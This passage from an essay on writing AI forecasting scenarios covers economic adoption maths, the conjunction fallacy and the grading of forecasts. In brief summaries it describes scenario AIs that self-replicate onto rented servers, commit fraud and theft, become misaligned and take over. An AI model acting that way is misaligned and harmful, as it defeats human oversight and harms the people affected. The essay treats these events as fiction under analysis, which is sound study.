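The book is therefore a conditional forecast. According to Baum, Hanson considers his scenario the most likely one if emulation happens. Hanson told Horgan in *When Simulations Replace Reality* that the scenario had at least a 1% chance of happening.

Hanson's weakest assumptions concern people. In a passage quoted on the economics site Econlib, he says he looks for what is likely if nobody makes a special effort to avoid it, and assumes that social systems will mostly fail to prevent outcomes many people dislike. He also usually assumes competitive markets with little regulation. These assumptions give a clear baseline, but they settle most political questions before the story begins. Biological humans lose all their wages in the scenario, even though they start out with the governments, the armies and most of the wealth.

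In a 2016 post on Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan estimates that only about 2% of Hanson's book is about biological humans. He also thinks political, economic and social bottlenecks will always stop the world economy from doubling in a year, while Hanson expects it to double every few weeks. A reader replied that an em needs only hardware, electricity and space, and that em politics would run at em speed too. That is a fair answer for institutions run by ems, but it doesn't cover human institutions, such as a parliament that has to approve the power stations.

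Caplan is also worried about war. Ems running at 1,000 times human speed would go through 1,000 generations in the 30 years of one human generation. If each em generation had a one in a thousand chance of fighting the humans (an invented figure), the chance of at least one such war in that time would be about 63% (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). A social risk that seems small enough to ignore over one human generation can therefore decide the outcome of a scenario with fast ems.

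Even good social science can't supply every premise. In another post on Econlib (2016), Caplan argues that everything depends on which people get copied, and that no standard theory covers this. He thinks at least 90% of Hanson's details are wrong if firms copy the most robot-like people and treat them as slaves. Baum finds other conclusions strained, such as one about em cities that relies on an article about Amazon's data centres. He also suspects that the pages on prediction markets, a longstanding interest of Hanson's, reflect what Hanson wants for society today. A writer who uses this method should say which premises come from established theory and which are their own judgement.

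### Carrying several subplots at once

Laine's *A History of the Future, 2025-2040* is closer in form to *AI 2027*. Laine covers named companies, models with specific dates and a contest between the United States and China, but returns to jobs, culture and politics as the technology changes.

In his story, AI can technically do most legal work by the end of 2025. Lawyers in many countries protect themselves with laws against automating their jobs. Employers still expect to need fewer junior staff, and not hiring is much easier than firing, so graduates struggle to find a first job while established lawyers keep theirs. In 2026 companies almost stop hiring new software engineers but fire few, because non-technical managers are afraid of breaking something and technical managers don't want smaller teams. The people who lose out are young, few and unlikely to vote, so they have little political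 influence.

The subplot about AI companions has more steps. Some users give up nearly all human company. In 2026 Australia and Canada ban under-16s from talking to non-educational AIs that have voices or human-like avatars. South Korea bans personalised companions in 2027, and the EU makes their users register. Heavy users get around the rules with open-source models. Governments introduce the rules partly because they worry about birth rates, but some politicians privately start to realise that an AI-powered economy won't need a large population.

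Laine also has the public react to AI in more than one way. The AI Deletionists want to return to the technology of 2020. The Content Minimalists refuse AI-made content and win compulsory labels for it in the EU, where the labels become as familiar as cookie notices. Other people devote their lives to their AI partners, or join one of the many small cults whose leaders use AI characters to attract followers.

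These developments affect the technology in turn. By 2027, companies have automated much of their routine digital work with fixed sequences of AI prompts. Staff work shorter hours and managers keep their teams. When more independent AI agents arrive, most of the easy work has already gone and much of the press is campaigning against them. The new agents therefore spread more slowly than a writer who tracked only benchmark scores would expect.

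An audio version, *A History of the Future, 2025-2040* (2025), has a timed outline that allows a rough comparison with *AI 2027*. Chapters mainly about society take up 3 of the 51 minutes on 2025 to 2027, 14 of the 41 minutes on 2027 to 2030, and 16 of the 44 minutes on 2030 to 2040. Overall, society gets about a quarter of the running time, compared with around a tenth of the paragraphs in the shared story of *AI 2027*. The true difference is probably larger, because Laine also covers jobs in his chapters on business and government.

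Laine gets this breadth by explaining the technology in less detail. *AI 2027* describes step by step how its AIs come to have the wrong goals. Laine just states that by 2027 researchers know how to train a model so that it will or won't let them change its goals later. One commenter on LessWrong thought he had simply declared the problem solved, and another asked for the reasoning behind the claim.

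A commenter also complained that AI progress seems to slow down mysteriously around 2030. Laine replied that the AIs keep improving but have to wait for expensive experiments, and that by then a lack of intelligence holds up hardly anything. The commenter read him as expecting the robot economy to double about once a year for decades, and expected it instead to grow as fast as grass within a year or two. Ten doublings make an economy about a thousand times larger, which takes ten years at one doubling a year and ten weeks at one doubling a week. The people in Laine's scenario have a decade to form movements and change laws only if the slower rate is right, and he defended that rate with general reasons instead of a calculation.

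### Changing who controls the technology

In *Advanced AI*, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) arrange the Centre's five scenarios on two axes: the speed of AI progress and how concentrated its development is. They call the positions approximate because they developed the scenarios from nine yes-or-no factors. Each scenario has two endings, for a total of ten outcomes.

The two endings of the "Big AI" scenario show why this is useful. In both, a few American companies sell agents that can do long office tasks with some human guidance, and the US government restricts powerful open models in early 2027.

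In the ending called "The agent economy", a European company trains a competitive model, and dissatisfied users can switch to slightly weaker open agents. Freelancers and small firms that use agents well do better. Many office workers struggle, and some governments test job guarantees and a tax on agents to pay for retraining.

In "Silicon blackmail", the big American companies reportedly divide the market among themselves. Unemployment rises, fewer students enrol in computer science, and people left behind by automation hold protests. When the EU enforces its rules, the companies start to pause their services there, and European businesses have few alternatives. The AI is roughly as capable as in the other ending, so most of the social difference comes from who controls it. *AI 2027* can't show this effect of control, because its two endings differ mainly in whether the AI is aligned.

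A set of scenarios can also include worlds without superintelligence. In one ending of the scenario "Plateau", a huge training run disappoints and AI shares crash, but doctors learn to check AI advice and most people have time to adapt.

The most detailed social movement is in "Diplomacy", one of the scenarios in the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*. In 2027 an AI agent called Nova copies itself to rented servers and collects about $140,000, mainly by fraud and theft. A few consumers already avoid AI on principle, and after the incident their way of life attracts millions. These "AI-refusers" support businesses that guarantee human-only service, and the concerns they share with privacy campaigners begin to influence European policy. In 2029 a cautious AI company asks governments to ban more capable models, and the United States and China agree to restrict public releases.

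Writing ten endings leaves each one with little technical depth. Each scenario starts with its main technical premises, such as a shortage of good training data in "Plateau", and these aren't built up from forecasts like those behind *AI 2027*. The numbers were also chosen to fit the stories. For instance, training compute at first grows 2.5 times a year in "Plateau" and 3.5 times a year in "Takeoff", and the growth then slows. Such numbers help readers compare the scenarios but can't show which is more likely.

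The method is also weak on social consequences. The Centre for Future Generations dropped job loss, public backlash and rapid uptake from its list of factors, because it saw backlash as a cause of the other factors and uptake as a result of them. It also deliberately left out most day-to-day disruption. As a result, no two scenarios combine the same AI with different amounts of job loss, so readers can't see what job loss would change by itself. Job loss might well matter, since people who lose their jobs can vote for a treaty or a ban.

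The number of bad endings isn't evidence of how likely they are, either. The Centre gave no probabilities, and it excluded scenarios with powerful open models but no large-scale misuse. It didn't consider that combination unlikely, but left it out because it thought misuse was more relevant to policymakers.

### From a capability to the next period

A writer can combine these methods by going through the same steps in every period:

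1. State what AI can now do, how often it fails and what it costs.
2. Ask who would adopt it, what they would have to spend besides the price of the AI, and whose permission they need.
3. Work out who gains and who loses.
4. Ask what the losers would do, and which of them have the money, votes or legal rights to do it.
5. Work out how their actions change the money, data and rules that AI developers have to work with in the next period.

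The earlier example of insurance clerks can illustrate these steps, again with invented figures. Suppose that in 2027 an AI agent can settle simple household claims, which take up 30% of a claims clerk's time. Connecting the agent to an insurer's old computer systems and testing it costs $3 million, and employing a clerk costs $60,000 a year.

An insurer with 1,000 clerks could save up to $18 million a year, so it could recover the cost in two months. One with 20 clerks could save $360,000 a year and would need more than eight years. Large insurers therefore adopt the agent in 2027, while small ones wait for a cheaper version. Regulators let the agent approve claims but require a person to sign every refusal.

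The large insurers gain, and so do customers with simple claims, who get their money within hours. The losers include graduates who would have become junior clerks, small insurers, and customers with difficult claims, who wait longer because there aren't enough people to sign refusals. The graduates don't know one another and have no contract to enforce, so most look for other work. The small insurers complain through their trade association. Customers with difficult claims can enforce their policies, and some sue.

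The lawsuits have the clearest effect on the technology. By 2028, judges ask for the reasons behind each delayed claim, and insurers pay more for an agent that keeps a reliable record than for a slightly cleverer one. AI companies respond to that demand. The large insurers also have a year of data for improving their agents, which widens their lead. A single industry won't change the pace of AI research, but if many industries buy agents this quickly, the fees help pay for the next big training run.

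The writer then begins 2028 with these facts and repeats the steps. Hanson's method is most useful for the second and third steps, where prices and competition largely determine what happens. Laine's example helps with the fourth. For the fifth, a writer can follow the Centre and write the same period twice, once with a single supplier of agents and once with ten.

### How quickly firms adopt AI

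The second step requires an adoption rate, which a writer can sometimes get from a survey. In responses to one US Census Bureau question, the share of firms using AI rose from about 18% in November 2025 to about 22% in July 2026. These figures come from *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). A writer could use them to estimate when half of firms will use AI.

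The simplest method is to extend a straight line. The share rose 4 percentage points in 8 months, or half a point a month. At that rate, it would rise the remaining 28 points to 50% in 56 months from July 2026, reaching it in March 2031.

New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve instead, slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again as few non-users remain. The usual choice is the logistic curve, on which the odds of using the technology grow by a constant factor. If p is the share of firms using AI, the odds are p / (1 − p):

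- November 2025: 0.18 / 0.82 = 0.220
- July 2026: 0.22 / 0.78 = 0.282
- Growth in 8 months: 0.282 / 0.220 = 1.285 (before rounding the odds)

At 50% the odds are 1, so getting there takes ln(1 / 0.282) / ln(1.285), or about 5.05, more 8-month periods. That is about 40 months, so the logistic curve reaches 50% in November 2029, 16 months before the straight line.

A straight line and a logistic curve both pass exactly through any two such points, so two points can't be used to choose between them. Rounding alone can also shift the forecast by more than two years. The straight line reaches 50% in November 2032 if the real rise was from 18.5% to 21.5%, but in March 2030 if it was from 17.5% to 22.5%. Sampling error would widen the range further.

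The logistic curve above also assumes that every firm will eventually use AI. If adoption levels off at 60%, a curve through the same two points reaches 50% in April 2031, about the same date as the straight line. If adoption levels off below 50%, it never reaches that mark. A writer therefore has to decide whether even very small firms, such as a plumber with one van, will ever report using AI in the Census survey.

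New readings won't settle the matter quickly, because the two original curves stay close together at first:

| Date | Straight line | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| November 2026 | 24.0% | 24.2% |
| July 2027 | 28.0% | 29.1% |
| July 2028 | 34.0% | 37.4% |
| July 2029 | 40.0% | 46.6% |

The writer should still redo the calculation with each new reading. Suppose the figure for November 2026 turned out to be 23%, one point below the forecast. The straight line through the first and latest points would then reach 50% in about April 2032, and the logistic curve through them in about October 2030, both roughly a year later than before. The readings must also come from the same question, because a change of wording can raise or lower the share without any firm changing what it does.

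In the story, "about half of firms adopt it between 2029 and 2032" reflects the writer's uncertainty better than a specific month would. If a later event depends on the date, the writer can pick a date and note how the event would change if adoption came two years later.

### From adoption to jobs

An adoption rate alone isn't enough to estimate how many jobs disappear. A firm may count as a user because one person drafts emails with a chatbot, and a firm with five employees counts as much as one with 50,000.

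Suppose the 22% of firms that use AI employ 40% of all clerks, and AI saves a quarter of those clerks' time (the last two figures are invented). If the firms have the same amount of work as before, they need 25% fewer clerks, which is 10% of all clerks. But lower costs may bring in more business. If the firms' work grows by 10%, they need 17.5% fewer clerks, or 7% of the total. If it grows by a third, they need as many clerks as before.

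Employers also have to turn the saved time into fewer posts, which they don't always do. In Laine's story, office staff work shorter hours because managers want to keep their teams. The effect also depends on how firms cut posts. If 15% of clerks leave each year anyway, the firms could make most of that 17.5% cut within a year by not replacing them. Nobody would be fired, but people applying for those jobs would lose out. Finally, the writer needs some idea of what new work appears, including checking the AI's output.

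Current evidence on young workers fits Laine's subplot. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. That gap is large, but the study didn't find the same thing across the workforce, as its title, which begins *No Widespread Displacement*, makes clear.

A 19% gap could mean that employment in exposed jobs fell by 19% while the comparison group stayed level, or that exposed jobs stayed level while the comparison group grew by 23%. It therefore doesn't show that AI has destroyed 19% of young people's jobs in those fields. The two cases would feel very different to a graduate and to a politician. The writer also needs to know how well the study rules out other causes, such as higher interest rates or companies that hired too many programmers a few years earlier.

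The adoption figure counts firms of every kind, while the employment figure compares groups of young workers, so it would be a mistake to multiply them and claim, for example, that jobs will fall by half of 19% once half of firms use AI. Together they support a more modest forecast that, in the late 2020s, the damage may show up first among people looking for their first office job and only slightly in the unemployment rate. Politicians who follow the unemployment rate may therefore react late. Parents may react sooner, and colleges sooner still if applications for some courses collapse.

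That forecast could fail if AI agents become reliable enough to replace experienced staff, because employers would then have a reason to fire people. A writer who expects this should state which capability changes the employers' decision and when it arrives.

### Faults to look for in a draft

Many drafts keep the presidents, parties and quarrels of the year they were written, even as jobs and companies change completely. *The Age of Em* is an extreme case, since it has light regulation throughout an era in which humans can't earn a living. Writers can begin by putting elections and the ends of leaders' terms on the calendar, then asking which party would gain by changing its position on AI. In Laine's story, for example, skilled political operators take over a campaign to pause AI and turn it into one about office jobs.

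Leaders may also act because of how they see themselves. In the comments, Laine cites *Moral Capital*, Christopher Brown's history of the British campaign against slavery. By Laine's account, early opposition owed more to Britons' belief that they were a uniquely free people than to arguments about the welfare of slaves. He expects American leaders' self-image as lovers of freedom to limit how they treat people whose work nobody needs. That is speculative, but a writer who looks only at interests would miss this possible reason for political change.

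Another common fault is to give the whole public one reaction. After the Nova incident in the Centre's "Diplomacy", "the public is stunned", and for a while no one in the story is pleased, indifferent or unaware. "Diplomacy" later corrects this by introducing the AI-refusers. A useful check is to name one group that benefits from the event and one that suffers, and to ask which of them votes, pays or can go on strike. Some people will be in both groups, like a father who saves money with an AI lawyer while his daughter can't find work at a law firm.

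Scenarios also tend to describe social effects without saying who causes them. In "Decentralised mayhem", the other ending of "Plateau", trust in digital news erodes and generational divides deepen. Both may be plausible, but readers can't tell who stopped trusting what, or what a newspaper might have done about it. The simplest fix is to make a person or an organisation the subject of the sentence, then check whether they have the means and a reason to do what the verb describes. "Trust erodes" might become "local papers close because readers can't tell their reports from fakes", which somebody could investigate or try to prevent.

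This check matters most when a capability seems to lead straight to a social effect. Laine assumed that by 2025 AI would match humans at persuasion in text-only experiments, yet he predicted little influence on elections. He reasoned that most persuasion depends on longer relationships, and he couldn't identify a political campaign with the technical skill to use AI well. Kokotajlo had predicted that AI propaganda would spread, and he now admits that he overestimated AI-powered persuasion.

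## How likely a detailed story is, and how readers take it

A story that explains who does what, and why, gives readers more to check. It is also less likely to come true as a whole, because each extra step also has to happen.

### Ten plausible steps

A claim that several things will all happen is a *conjunction*. It can never be more probable than the least probable of them, and it is usually much less probable. Suppose the story about insurance clerks has ten steps, from the release of a reliable claims agent to a law that limits its use, and each step has an 80% chance if the earlier ones have happened. The chance is then 64% for the first two steps together, 33% for the first five and 11% for all ten (0.8¹⁰). Someone who judges the steps one at a time could be right that each is likely and still be wrong to expect the whole story. For the story to have even odds, each step would need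 a chance of about 93%.

In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, Marcus used this kind of arithmetic against the story by Kokotajlo's team. He supposed that the story needs eight unlikely things to happen and gave each a 5% chance, which he thought generous. For simplicity he treated them as independent, which makes the chance of all eight happening about 4 in 100 billion.

Marcus is right that the complete story is improbable, but his figure is so small because he assumes the eight events are independent, which is a poor assumption. An AI that automates coding makes it more likely that AI will soon automate the rest of AI research, and both developments make governments more likely to intervene. If the first event has a 5% chance and each of the other seven has a 50% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the probability of the complete story is about 0.04%, which is ten million times his figure.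 If each of the seven has an 80% chance, the probability is about 1%.

An outcome can also be more likely than any one way of reaching it. AI could escape human control in 2033, with three companies equally advanced and no model weights stolen. *AI 2027* would then be wrong about almost everything except the outcome that worries its authors most. Marcus makes a better point about timing, which is that a delay in any step also delays every later step.

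### Why detail is convincing

People often judge a detailed story more probable than a vague one, even though adding a detail can never make a story more probable. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described a woman called Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared about social justice and had joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked 142 students whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller, or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the second answer, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. This mistake is called the *conjunction fallacy*. Training in statistics or decision science helped only when the comparison was obvious. In a similar test, 36% of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses made the mistake. But when the two statements were in a list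 of eight, 85% of doctoral students in decision science made it.

In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman also gave questions to 115 people at an international forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations that year. A second pair of questions was about American oil consumption, and students answered a similar pair about a flood.

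| Outcome in 1983 | Average estimate for the outcome alone | Average estimate with a cause added |
|---|---|---|
| Suspension of US–Soviet relations (cause: invasion of Poland) | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| 30% fall in US oil consumption (cause: sharp rise in oil prices) | 0.22% | 0.36% |
| Flood that drowns over 1,000 people (cause: Californian earthquake) | 2.2% | 3.1% |

(The averages are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high answers. The flood question without a cause covered all of North America, so it left room for many other floods.)

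Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely both are together, and that their answer to the easier question raises their answer to the harder one. A reader of *AI 2027* might decide that a company would "probably" keep racing if China were two months behind, then remember that answer as a judgement of the whole story.

Motives have a similar effect. Students read about a businessman under police investigation and ranked what the police might find by likelihood. When one possibility was that he had killed an employee, 23% ranked it above his being a drug addict. The figure was 50% when the list said he had killed the employee to stop him talking to the police. A scenario writer who explains why a president acts therefore helps critics but also makes the story more persuasive than it should be.

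A common objection is that people in ordinary conversation use "probable" to mean something like "plausible" or "a good explanation". That may explain some of the answers about Linda, but the forecasters gave percentages. In another test, students could win $25 by betting on a sequence of die rolls, and 65% chose a sequence that could win only if a shorter one on the list also won.

A different objection applies to the forecasters. Each saw only one version of a question, so none of them contradicted themselves. Some in the first group may never have thought of an invasion of Poland, which the second group's question suggested as a way relations could break down. Perhaps 0.14% was too low and the detail brought people closer to a sensible answer. Similarly, a reader of *AI 2027* who had never considered that an AI company might lose control of its systems should probably think it more likely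 after reading a plausible account of how it could happen. The experiment shows that detail raises estimates, but in a particular case readers can't easily tell whether they have corrected an oversight or been misled by a good story.

Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to bring out the mistake, so the percentages don't measure how often people make it in everyday life. They warned against using scenarios to estimate probabilities, though they thought scenarios could stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible. *Burdensome Details*, an essay on the conjunction fallacy, applies the warning to futurists, who could add many unsupported claims to a few strong ones. It adds that correcting oneself when shown a detailed option and a simpler one side by side doesn't cure the general habit. Readers of a scenario almost never get that comparison, because scenarios aren't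 published alongside a version without the details.

### Imagining an outcome

Imagining an event may be enough to make it seem more likely. The psychologist John Carroll reported in 1978 that people who had imagined Jimmy Carter winning the 1976 US presidential election thought his victory more likely than people who had imagined Gerald Ford winning. Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter (1982) found that imagining also affected behaviour. They told some homeowners about the benefits of cable television and asked others to picture themselves enjoying those benefits. About 47% of those who pictured the benefits later subscribed, compared with about 20% of those who were only told about them.

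These studies are old and fairly small, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size. The homeowners also pictured their own living rooms. Readers may find it harder to imagine themselves in a scenario where a committee of officials votes on an AI system than in one that follows a laid-off clerk through a day.

Detailed scenarios can lead even experts to overestimate probabilities. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who spent two decades studying political forecasts, described exercises in which specialists worked through detailed routes to several possible futures for a country. The futures were mutually exclusive and their probabilities should have added up to 100%, but after the exercises the total was higher. The effect was stronger among experts who drew on many different ideas, because they could see how almost anything might happen,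 even though they generally forecast better than those with one big idea.

This casts doubt on Kokotajlo's hope that more scenarios would make readers less certain of any one. Readers may instead give each scenario too high a probability, unless somebody makes them add up the figures. Suppose a reader gives three mutually exclusive scenarios probabilities of 60%, 50% and 40%, which total 150%. Scaling them to total 100% gives 40%, 33% and 27%, but leaves no probability for a future that nobody wrote about. If the reader gives such a future a 25% chance, the three scenarios get 30%, 25% and 20%.

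### Which details the authors stand behind

Kokotajlo told Sun in the interview for jasmi.news that the probability of *AI 2027* happening exactly as written is "extremely small", but he expects events to resemble it in broad outline. On this view, the forecast covers a large family of similar stories, and the team wrote out one of them.

The arithmetic partly supports him. One exact story about insurers, with named firms and particular months, might have a 1 in 10,000 chance. If it belongs to a family of 2,000 equally likely stories that differ only in the names and months, the family has a 20% chance. Tversky and Kahneman make the related point that a forecast of 6% to 9% inflation is more likely to be wrong than one of 3% to 12%, but may well be better because it is more informative.

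The defence works only if readers know which stories belong to the family. Otherwise an author can count any future with powerful AI and a worried government as a success. In his interview with AXRP, Lifland went some way towards sorting the important features from the filler:

| Feature of *AI 2027* | How firmly the authors held it |
|---|---|
| The AIs are misaligned | Their most likely view |
| The government becomes heavily involved | Their most likely view |
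| The takeoff happens in 2027 | One of the likeliest years, but earlier than their medians |
| The AIs' particular goals | Perhaps 10% or 20% |
| Misaligned AIs in control go on to kill everyone | Below 50% for Lifland, close to 50% for many co-authors |
| About two years pass between superintelligence and the killing | They hadn't thought much about the exact timing |

The row about killing everyone is surprising because that is the event most readers will remember, and they couldn't guess from the story alone that its authors thought extinction was about 50% likely even after an AI takeover. Lifland thinks an AI in control could keep people alive using few resources and might have reasons to. In his view, humanity has already lost by the end of 2027, and the biological weapon in 2030 is one of several ways the story could end.

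Even a scenario's broad outline is a conjunction of several claims. In an invented example, the timing has a 30% chance, misalignment has a 60% chance given the timing, and heavy government involvement has a 70% chance given both, so the chance of all three is about 13%. An author who defends only the broad outline should still say how likely it is.

A detail that looks like filler may support the rest of the plot. Kokotajlo and colleagues invented OpenBrain to avoid singling out a real company, and put its rivals three to nine months behind. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, objects that the leading companies are nearly level and that competition between them is a large part of the story. (The essay gives its author's views, not the institute's.) If OpenBrain's American rivals are only weeks behind, it can't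 safely pause for a few months, and the slowdown ending becomes much harder to believe. Writers can test whether a detail is filler by changing it and checking which later events would have to change.

### Why the likeliest story is untypical

Lifland's example of a wild event with a 3% chance each month also shows that the most likely story can still be atypical. Over 24 months, the chance of no such event is 48%, of exactly one 36%, and of two or more 16%. A story with no wild event is therefore the most likely of the three, even though there is a 52% chance that at least one happens.

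The complete story with no upheaval has a 48% chance, more than any other single story. A complete story whose only upheaval comes in month nine, for example, has a 1.5% chance (0.03 × 0.97²³), so the calm story is about 32 times as likely. Yet at least one upheaval is slightly more likely than none, because there are so many months in which one could happen.

The calm story becomes even less typical when more kinds of upheaval are possible. Suppose a war, a financial crash, a severe cyberattack, a major scandal and a sudden new law each have a 3% chance of happening in any month, independently of one another. The chance that none of them happens in two years is under 3%. The calm story is still more likely than any other single story, but a forecaster who relied on it to predict whether anything dramatic would happen would be wrong about 97 times in 100.

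The MIRI essay makes this criticism of *AI 2027*, which it calls unrealistically smooth. It also argues that the missing events affect the dates, because a breakthrough in computer chips could bring superintelligence forward slightly, but a war over Taiwan or a strict law could delay it by years. Leaving out surprises therefore tends to make a scenario too fast as well as too smooth. Construction planners make the same mistake when they add up how long each job should take without allowing time for accidents.

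One solution is to place upheavals at random. A writer can generate a random number between 0 and 1 for each month in a spreadsheet, include an upheaval whenever the number is below 0.03, then choose what the upheaval is and work out its consequences. This produces more typical stories, but the author won't expect the upheavals in the particular months where they occur, so readers need to know that they were placed at random. Writing two or three versions with different draws would also show which parts of the story stay the same despite an upheaval, though few teams have the time to do that for a scenario as long as *AI 2027*.

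### The most likely year and the median year

A similar gap separates the most likely year from the median year. Suppose a forecaster gives a 5% chance that the takeoff begins in 2026 or earlier, 20% that it begins in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029. The forecaster spreads the remaining 50% thinly over later years and "never". The most likely year is 2027, but the median is the end of 2029. This forecaster would call 2027 the best single guess but still give a 75% chance that the takeoff begins later or not at all.

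The authors' real forecasts have a similar shape, with the most likely year earlier than the median. When Lifland spoke to AXRP in 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AI that outperforms top human experts at practically everything was about 2030. His most likely year was around 2028 or 2029, and he gave a 20% chance to the end of 2027. He later moved back towards 2027. According to the MIRI essay, the forecasts on Metaculus and on Manifold, another public prediction site, peaked around the end of 2027 but had medians in 2031.

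Even a story that uses the median for every step won't be a median story. Lifland's median for an AI that fully automates coding was about 2032, and his median for one that beats top experts was about 2035. Those dates are about three years apart, but his median for the time between the two milestones was only 1.25 years. He explained that this happens when a forecaster adds durations that have a small chance of being very long.

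Suppose a project has two stages, and each is equally likely to take one, two or nine years, independently of the other. The nine equally likely totals are 2, 3, 3, 4, 10, 10, 11, 11 and 18 years, so the median for the whole project is 10 years. Adding the two stages' medians gives only four years. The project usually takes longer than that because either stage could be slow, and one slow stage is enough to delay the whole project. A writer who gives every period its median length will therefore usually finish the story too early, and the error tends to grow with the number of periods. A better method is to estimate the date of the final event directly and then check whether the steps leave room for delays.

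Few readers will do such calculations, and the title *AI 2027* made them less likely to try. Lifland said the title was one reason people focused on the date more than the team had expected. Some took 2027 as an exact prediction, and others were annoyed to learn that it wasn't the team's median forecast. On 22 November 2025, more than seven months after publication, the team added a note to the front page explaining the difference.

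The note corrects the mistake, but it came after most of the publicity. The MIRI essay had predicted that people would later call the scenario too fast, because some unlikely event would have delayed things. Its author wished the team had made the same prediction more prominently, rather than in places such as a footnote.

### Can a scenario help to bring about what it describes?

Some critics think the greater danger is that people will believe the story and act on it. According to Sun's introduction to the jasmi.news interview, Saffron Huang, who researches AI's effects on society, and others argue that *AI 2027* hides the points at which people could change the outcome and uses its authors' credentials to make doom seem inevitable.

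In the story, a committee of ten officials and executives makes a decision behind closed doors that determines whether humanity survives. Readers who aren't on that committee could reasonably conclude that there is nothing for them to do. But the MIRI essay, which accepts most of the scenario and describes the race ending as its only realistic path, still concludes that people should push hard for a slowdown.

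Like the team, Marcus wants to slow the race, but he thinks the story speeds it up in two ways. It supports the companies' claim that superintelligence is near, which helps them raise money. Its plot of rivalry between America and China also gives hawks in both countries a reason to fund faster development, and draws attention away from international cooperation on safety. He worries that readers will come to see superintelligence as unstoppable and achievable only by today's companies.

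Kokotajlo told Sun he was worried that companies would put *AI 2027* in their presentations to investors, and would cite competition with China to justify taking less care. But he doubts that the scenario makes much difference to them, because companies that want to go faster will find reasons with or without it. He also thinks the public needs to know where AI is heading. He compared keeping quiet to not warning the passengers of a bus that is heading for a cliff, for fear that the driver would accelerate.

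These replies are in some tension, since one depends on the story having little influence on companies and the other on it having a good deal of influence on everyone else. They can both be true, because executives already hear every day that superintelligence may be near, while many voters have never considered it. Investors and politicians fall somewhere in between. Marcus notes that Vice President Vance says he has read the story. The plot can be read as a warning about losing control of AI, which may make a politician want to slow down, or as a warning about China, which may make them want to speed up.

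Another worry is that future AI models, which learn from enormous amounts of text, might learn from stories about AI takeovers that this is how AIs behave. Kokotajlo answered that a company whose AI is safe only as long as it hasn't read such a story has already built it badly. He compared the AI to a rocket with raccoons living in the machinery. The engineers should remove the raccoons, but nobody should get on the rocket even then. This is a good argument against relying on filtered training data, but it leaves open whether the stories affect models, and Kokotajlo agreed that companies should remove *AI 2027* from the training data anyway.

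The team's evidence about human readers is mostly impressions. Lifland told AXRP that the response was much larger than he had expected, around the 90th percentile of his predictions, and that many people had moved in the right direction by taking the possibility of rapid progress more seriously. The people he heard from presumably had stronger reactions than most. To test the effect properly, researchers would randomly assign half the readers to the story and half to a plain summary of the same claims. They would then ask everyone how likely the events are and which policies they support, and ask again some months later. This could separate the effect of the narrative from that of the information, which matters for the charge of inevitability. If both groups became equally fatalistic, the problem would be the claims rather than the storytelling.

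### Labels that help

Authors can prevent some misreadings by stating at the start what kind of document they have written. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) says its scenario set is meant to clarify how different assumptions lead to different policy problems, not to predict a single outcome. The AI Futures Project put "Plan A" in the title of its second scenario because it is a recommendation. But the title also includes a year, 2040, so readers may focus on the date as they did with *AI 2027*. A title without a year would probably attract less attention, so an author who wants to start a public conversation may prefer to keep the year. That author should then put the median date for the event, and the chance of it happening by the title year, next to the title.

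A label should also identify whose forecast it is. When the team first published its later timelines model, it put results based on Lifland's assumptions on the front page and stated this beside the graphs. Journalists still attributed the results to Kokotajlo because he was better known. A team whose members disagree could give each member's median in the first paragraph, where a journalist is more likely to see it.

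Tversky and Kahneman found two simple ways to reduce the conjunction fallacy. They asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage both were over 55 and had had one. In this version, 65% of the students gave the second group a higher figure, which is impossible because it is part of the first. When students also had to estimate the percentage of men over 55, 31% made the mistake. When the researchers asked for numbers out of 100 men instead of percentages, 25% did. With both changes, 11% did.

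A scenario writer can use both methods by counting futures. For the story about insurance clerks, the label might read as follows (with invented numbers):

- Of 100 futures, 60 have an AI agent that reliably settles simple claims by the end of 2027.
- In 45 of those 60, most large insurers use such an agent by the end of 2028.
- In 30 of those 45, large insurers hire less than half as many junior clerks in 2029 as they did in 2026.
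- The names, the months and the lawsuit are illustrations.

Readers can see that the main story has a 30% chance, and that more futures drop out at the first step than at either of the others. They can also replace any of the numbers with their own. The students were estimating heart attacks, so the method may work less well for events that nobody has seen before. The counts are also still only the author's judgement. An author who can't choose between 20 and 40 for the last count should print the range.

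## Grading scenarios against what happened

Once a scenario's dates have passed, readers can check it against events instead of relying on its author's estimate of how likely it was. This takes more judgement than scoring a yes-or-no forecast, because the grader first has to decide what the story claimed.

### How to grade a story

In early 2025 a reader graded the parts of *What 2026 Looks Like* that cover 2022 to 2024 and posted the results on LessWrong. The reader noted anything that could count as a meaningful prediction, but some of these predictions were hard to test. For example, the story's remark that "the hype is building" became a claim about 2022 that didn't specify how to measure hype.

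Graders should make this list before they look up what happened, because afterwards it is tempting to skip an awkward sentence or read a vague one generously. A second reader can also catch claims the grader missed. The LessWrong grader had o3-mini, a small OpenAI model, extract claims from part of the same text. The model listed 29, and the grader accepted 23, including two the grader had missed. The model was much worse at judging outcomes. It gave a verdict on a prediction about 2030, which was still in the future. On a scale from 0 to 2, its scores differed from the grader's by 0.75 on average, partly because it couldn't search the web.

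The grader scored each claim using a scheme from Arb, a research firm that had graded the predictions of well-known futurists. A claim gets 0 for correctness if it is clearly wrong, 1 if it is unclear or a near miss, and 2 if it is clearly right. It also gets a difficulty score from 1, if it was already generally known, to 5, if no existing trend suggested it. The claim's "smartness" is the product of the two scores.

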